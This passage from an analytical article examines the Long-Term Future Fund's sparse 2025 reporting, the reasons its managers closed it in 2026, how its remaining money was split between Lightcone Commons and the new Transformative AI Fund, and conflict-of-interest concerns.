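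| Applications decided | 134, including 97 desk rejections | not published |
| Acceptance rate, without desk rejections | 56.8% | not published |
| Acceptance rate, with desk rejections | 15.7% | not published |
| Grants with written reasons | 3 | none |

The longest explanation concerns $137,000 over two years for Crustacean Compassion, a British group that campaigns for crabs, lobsters and prawns. British law recognises these animals as sentient but has no specific rules for slaughtering them humanely. The fund hoped the group would get the government to publish such rules, including a ban on boiling the animals alive. It also judged that no other group was doing as much to change British policy on them, so the money was likely to make a difference. Donors can dispute this reasoning, for instance by asking whether the government would have acted anyway, but the LTFF gave its donors no reasoning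 to assess.

The animal fund's report also has weaknesses. Star Farm Pakistan's grant is $47,000 in the write-up but $27,000 in the list of payments, and only the lower figure fits the published total. The LTFF's old reports sometimes described disagreements among the managers, but none of the three write-ups does. One reader commented on EA Funds' forum version to ask whether the fund planned to publish any cost-effectiveness analyses.

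Still, the report shows why a fund should publish both what it approves and what it pays. The animal fund paid only 38% of the money it approved in those six months. Two grants involving partner organisations account for $348,000 of the difference, and the rest, nearly $1.2 million, appears to have been approved but not yet paid. At the same ratio, the LTFF's $1.16 million in payments would imply about $3 million in approvals, which was Manifund's original guess for the year. The match is probably a coincidence, because the LTFF paid out too little in 2026 to have cleared such a backlog, but a report with both figures would have settled the question.

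Both funds paused, so the pause can't explain why only one of them reported. One known difference is staffing. The animal fund had a full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, whose team spent the pause working on strategy, while the LTFF was waiting for CEA to hire someone. In its review of 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) called the animal fund a "proof of concept" for giving its other funds full-time chairs. But the animal fund also raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years together, so its success can't all be credited to staffing.

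### Why the managers stepped back

By February 2026, six months before the LTFF closed, CEA expected to relaunch it with a new name and an updated scope once it had found a full-time chair. On 11 August Parikh announced that he and the other managers were stepping back. He wrote that they had decided to close the fund because donors had trusted these particular managers to spend the money. *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, a notice on EA Funds' website, attributes the decision to EA Funds instead. The two accounts are compatible, since EA Funds also said it had agreed the closure with the managers. But it is unclear whether the managers' wish to leave came before or after CEA's wish for a full-time chair.

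Parikh spoke only for himself and warned that other managers might disagree with some of his reasons. His first was that the fund was no longer so unusual, because other grantmakers now ran large programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building, and people were working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. This hardly explains why anyone would stop making grants, since Parikh thought there had rarely been a more exciting time to make them, but it does mean that the LTFF's closure would matter less than it once would have.

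The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants.

Parikh's doubts about full-time grantmaking put him at odds with CEA's plans. He accepted that CEA benefits from full-time staff, who can work through many small applications and coordinate with the people handling payments. But he did not think a shortage of evaluators' hours was the main obstacle to spending billions well. He was more worried about whether people in AI safety could notice an important idea that others underrate and act on it quickly. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this, because their past commitments make it hard to change course and they have to seek out information that someone running an organisation can't avoid.

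CEA took the opposite approach with TAIF. The fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. In its launch post, EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. EA Funds argues that the field has too few organisations to use such sums, and that creating more requires early-stage funders who act fast and tolerate failure.

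The 2025 record supports CEA's side on volume and reporting, since the part-time LTFF made few grants and explained none of them. It doesn't test Parikh's point about judgement. That would require comparing what grants chosen by full-time and part-time managers achieved, which nobody seems to have done.

Parikh's remaining reason was friction with CEA. Most LTFF grants caused CEA no difficulty, he wrote, but many of those that excited him most went to individuals or for-profit companies, or paid for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to legal risk, and some could have damaged its reputation or that of effective altruism. Over time, he found himself considering only grants that CEA could easily handle.

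He did not blame CEA for this, calling it "a reasonable trade for CEA to make", though not one he wanted to make himself. He said other managers felt much the same. Because he saw it as a matter of preference, he said TAIF would not inherit the problem. This is only partly convincing, because paying an individual or a company involves the same legal work whoever runs the fund, so TAIF will face the same limits unless CEA's procedures improve. Parikh understood that CEA was working on this and that these kinds of grants remained within TAIF's scope.

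### The remaining $3.7 million

Parikh and his colleagues decided to spend about $2.8 million, or three-quarters of the balance, on existing LTFF applications and other longtermist projects. The remaining $0.9 million or so, which EA Funds rounds up to $1 million, would go to TAIF as a seed grant. The announcement describes the plan twice, and one version gives the managers' share as "up to three-quarters". The split would let the managers use up their share without lowering their funding bar much, and let TAIF make grants before it had raised any money. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* treats the seed grant as a good sign, because the managers could have given the money out themselves.

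Most of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons. In August, Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) listed about $2 million from the LTFF in a first round that he expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. That would leave around $0.8 million for the LTFF's normal process. The managers copied to the platform nearly all live applications whose applicants had agreed to share them, so those people did not have to apply again.

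On the platform, each evaluator ranks projects by which should get money first. Funders can rank projects too, or they can rank the evaluators whose judgement they want to follow. When several funders back the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose the LTFF had $2 million to give and Jaan Tallinn, the round's largest funder, had $10 million. If both wanted to give a project $120,000, the LTFF would pay $20,000 and Tallinn $100,000. If only the LTFF wanted the project to have another $30,000, it would pay all of that itself. Splitting costs could therefore spread the LTFF's money across many more projects than the fund could have supported alone, but it makes it harder to say what the fund's donors paid for.

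Two LTFF managers, Habryka and Parikh, were also evaluators in the round. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the platform. Parikh heads the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which planned to contribute about $2 million of its own. Lightcone normally charges a 3% platform fee and passes another 2% to evaluators, but it waived both for the LTFF to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. On $2 million, the waiver is worth about $100,000.

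A commenter welcomed the waiver but objected that conflicts of interest are mainly about who gets the grants. The commenter wrote that in such a small field, many recipients will inevitably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, and thought this was acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

The objection seems right, since the grants are worth about twenty times the fees. Parikh's best defence is that LTFF donors had chosen to rely on these managers, and using them as evaluators respects that choice. But donors still need to know when an evaluator has ties to a recipient. Lightcone Commons encourages but does not require evaluators to explain their rankings, and by default only funders and other evaluators on the platform can see the rankings.

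By 14 November the first round was over, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* invited visitors to read a report on the results. It is not clear how much of the LTFF's money the round used, because the $2 million was an estimate from August and funders could change their budgets or withdraw until they locked in their final choices. They then had two months to pay, so some recipients may still be waiting for their money in December 2026.

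### Reporting by the new fund

EA Funds has promised much fuller reporting for TAIF. It plans to publish a report every quarter, at least initially, with totals by cause area and grant size, and some assessment of impact. The reports will also include the reasons for a representative selection of grants and figures on how quickly the fund replies. Public grants will continue to appear in the database.

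The new fund, TAIF, will leave private grants out of the database but count them in its reports' totals. Anyone could then subtract the public grants from the total to find how much went to private ones, which LTFF donors could not reliably do for 2025. LTFF applicants could decline a public report, but TAIF will keep a grant private only if it concludes, after discussing it with the recipient, that the work should not be public.

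EA Funds said the first report would appear before the end of 2026. It does not seem to have come out by early December, though it is not yet late. EA Funds gave no target for response times in the launch post because it did not want to publish numbers it might miss, and it warned that replies would be slower in the first few months. It asked people to judge TAIF by its quarterly reports instead of the launch post.

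Giving What We Can is also waiting for TAIF to build a track record. It evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations, but it does not extend that verdict to TAIF, which has new managers and a slightly different remit. It lists TAIF as a supported programme rather than a recommended one, and will most likely evaluate it in early 2027.
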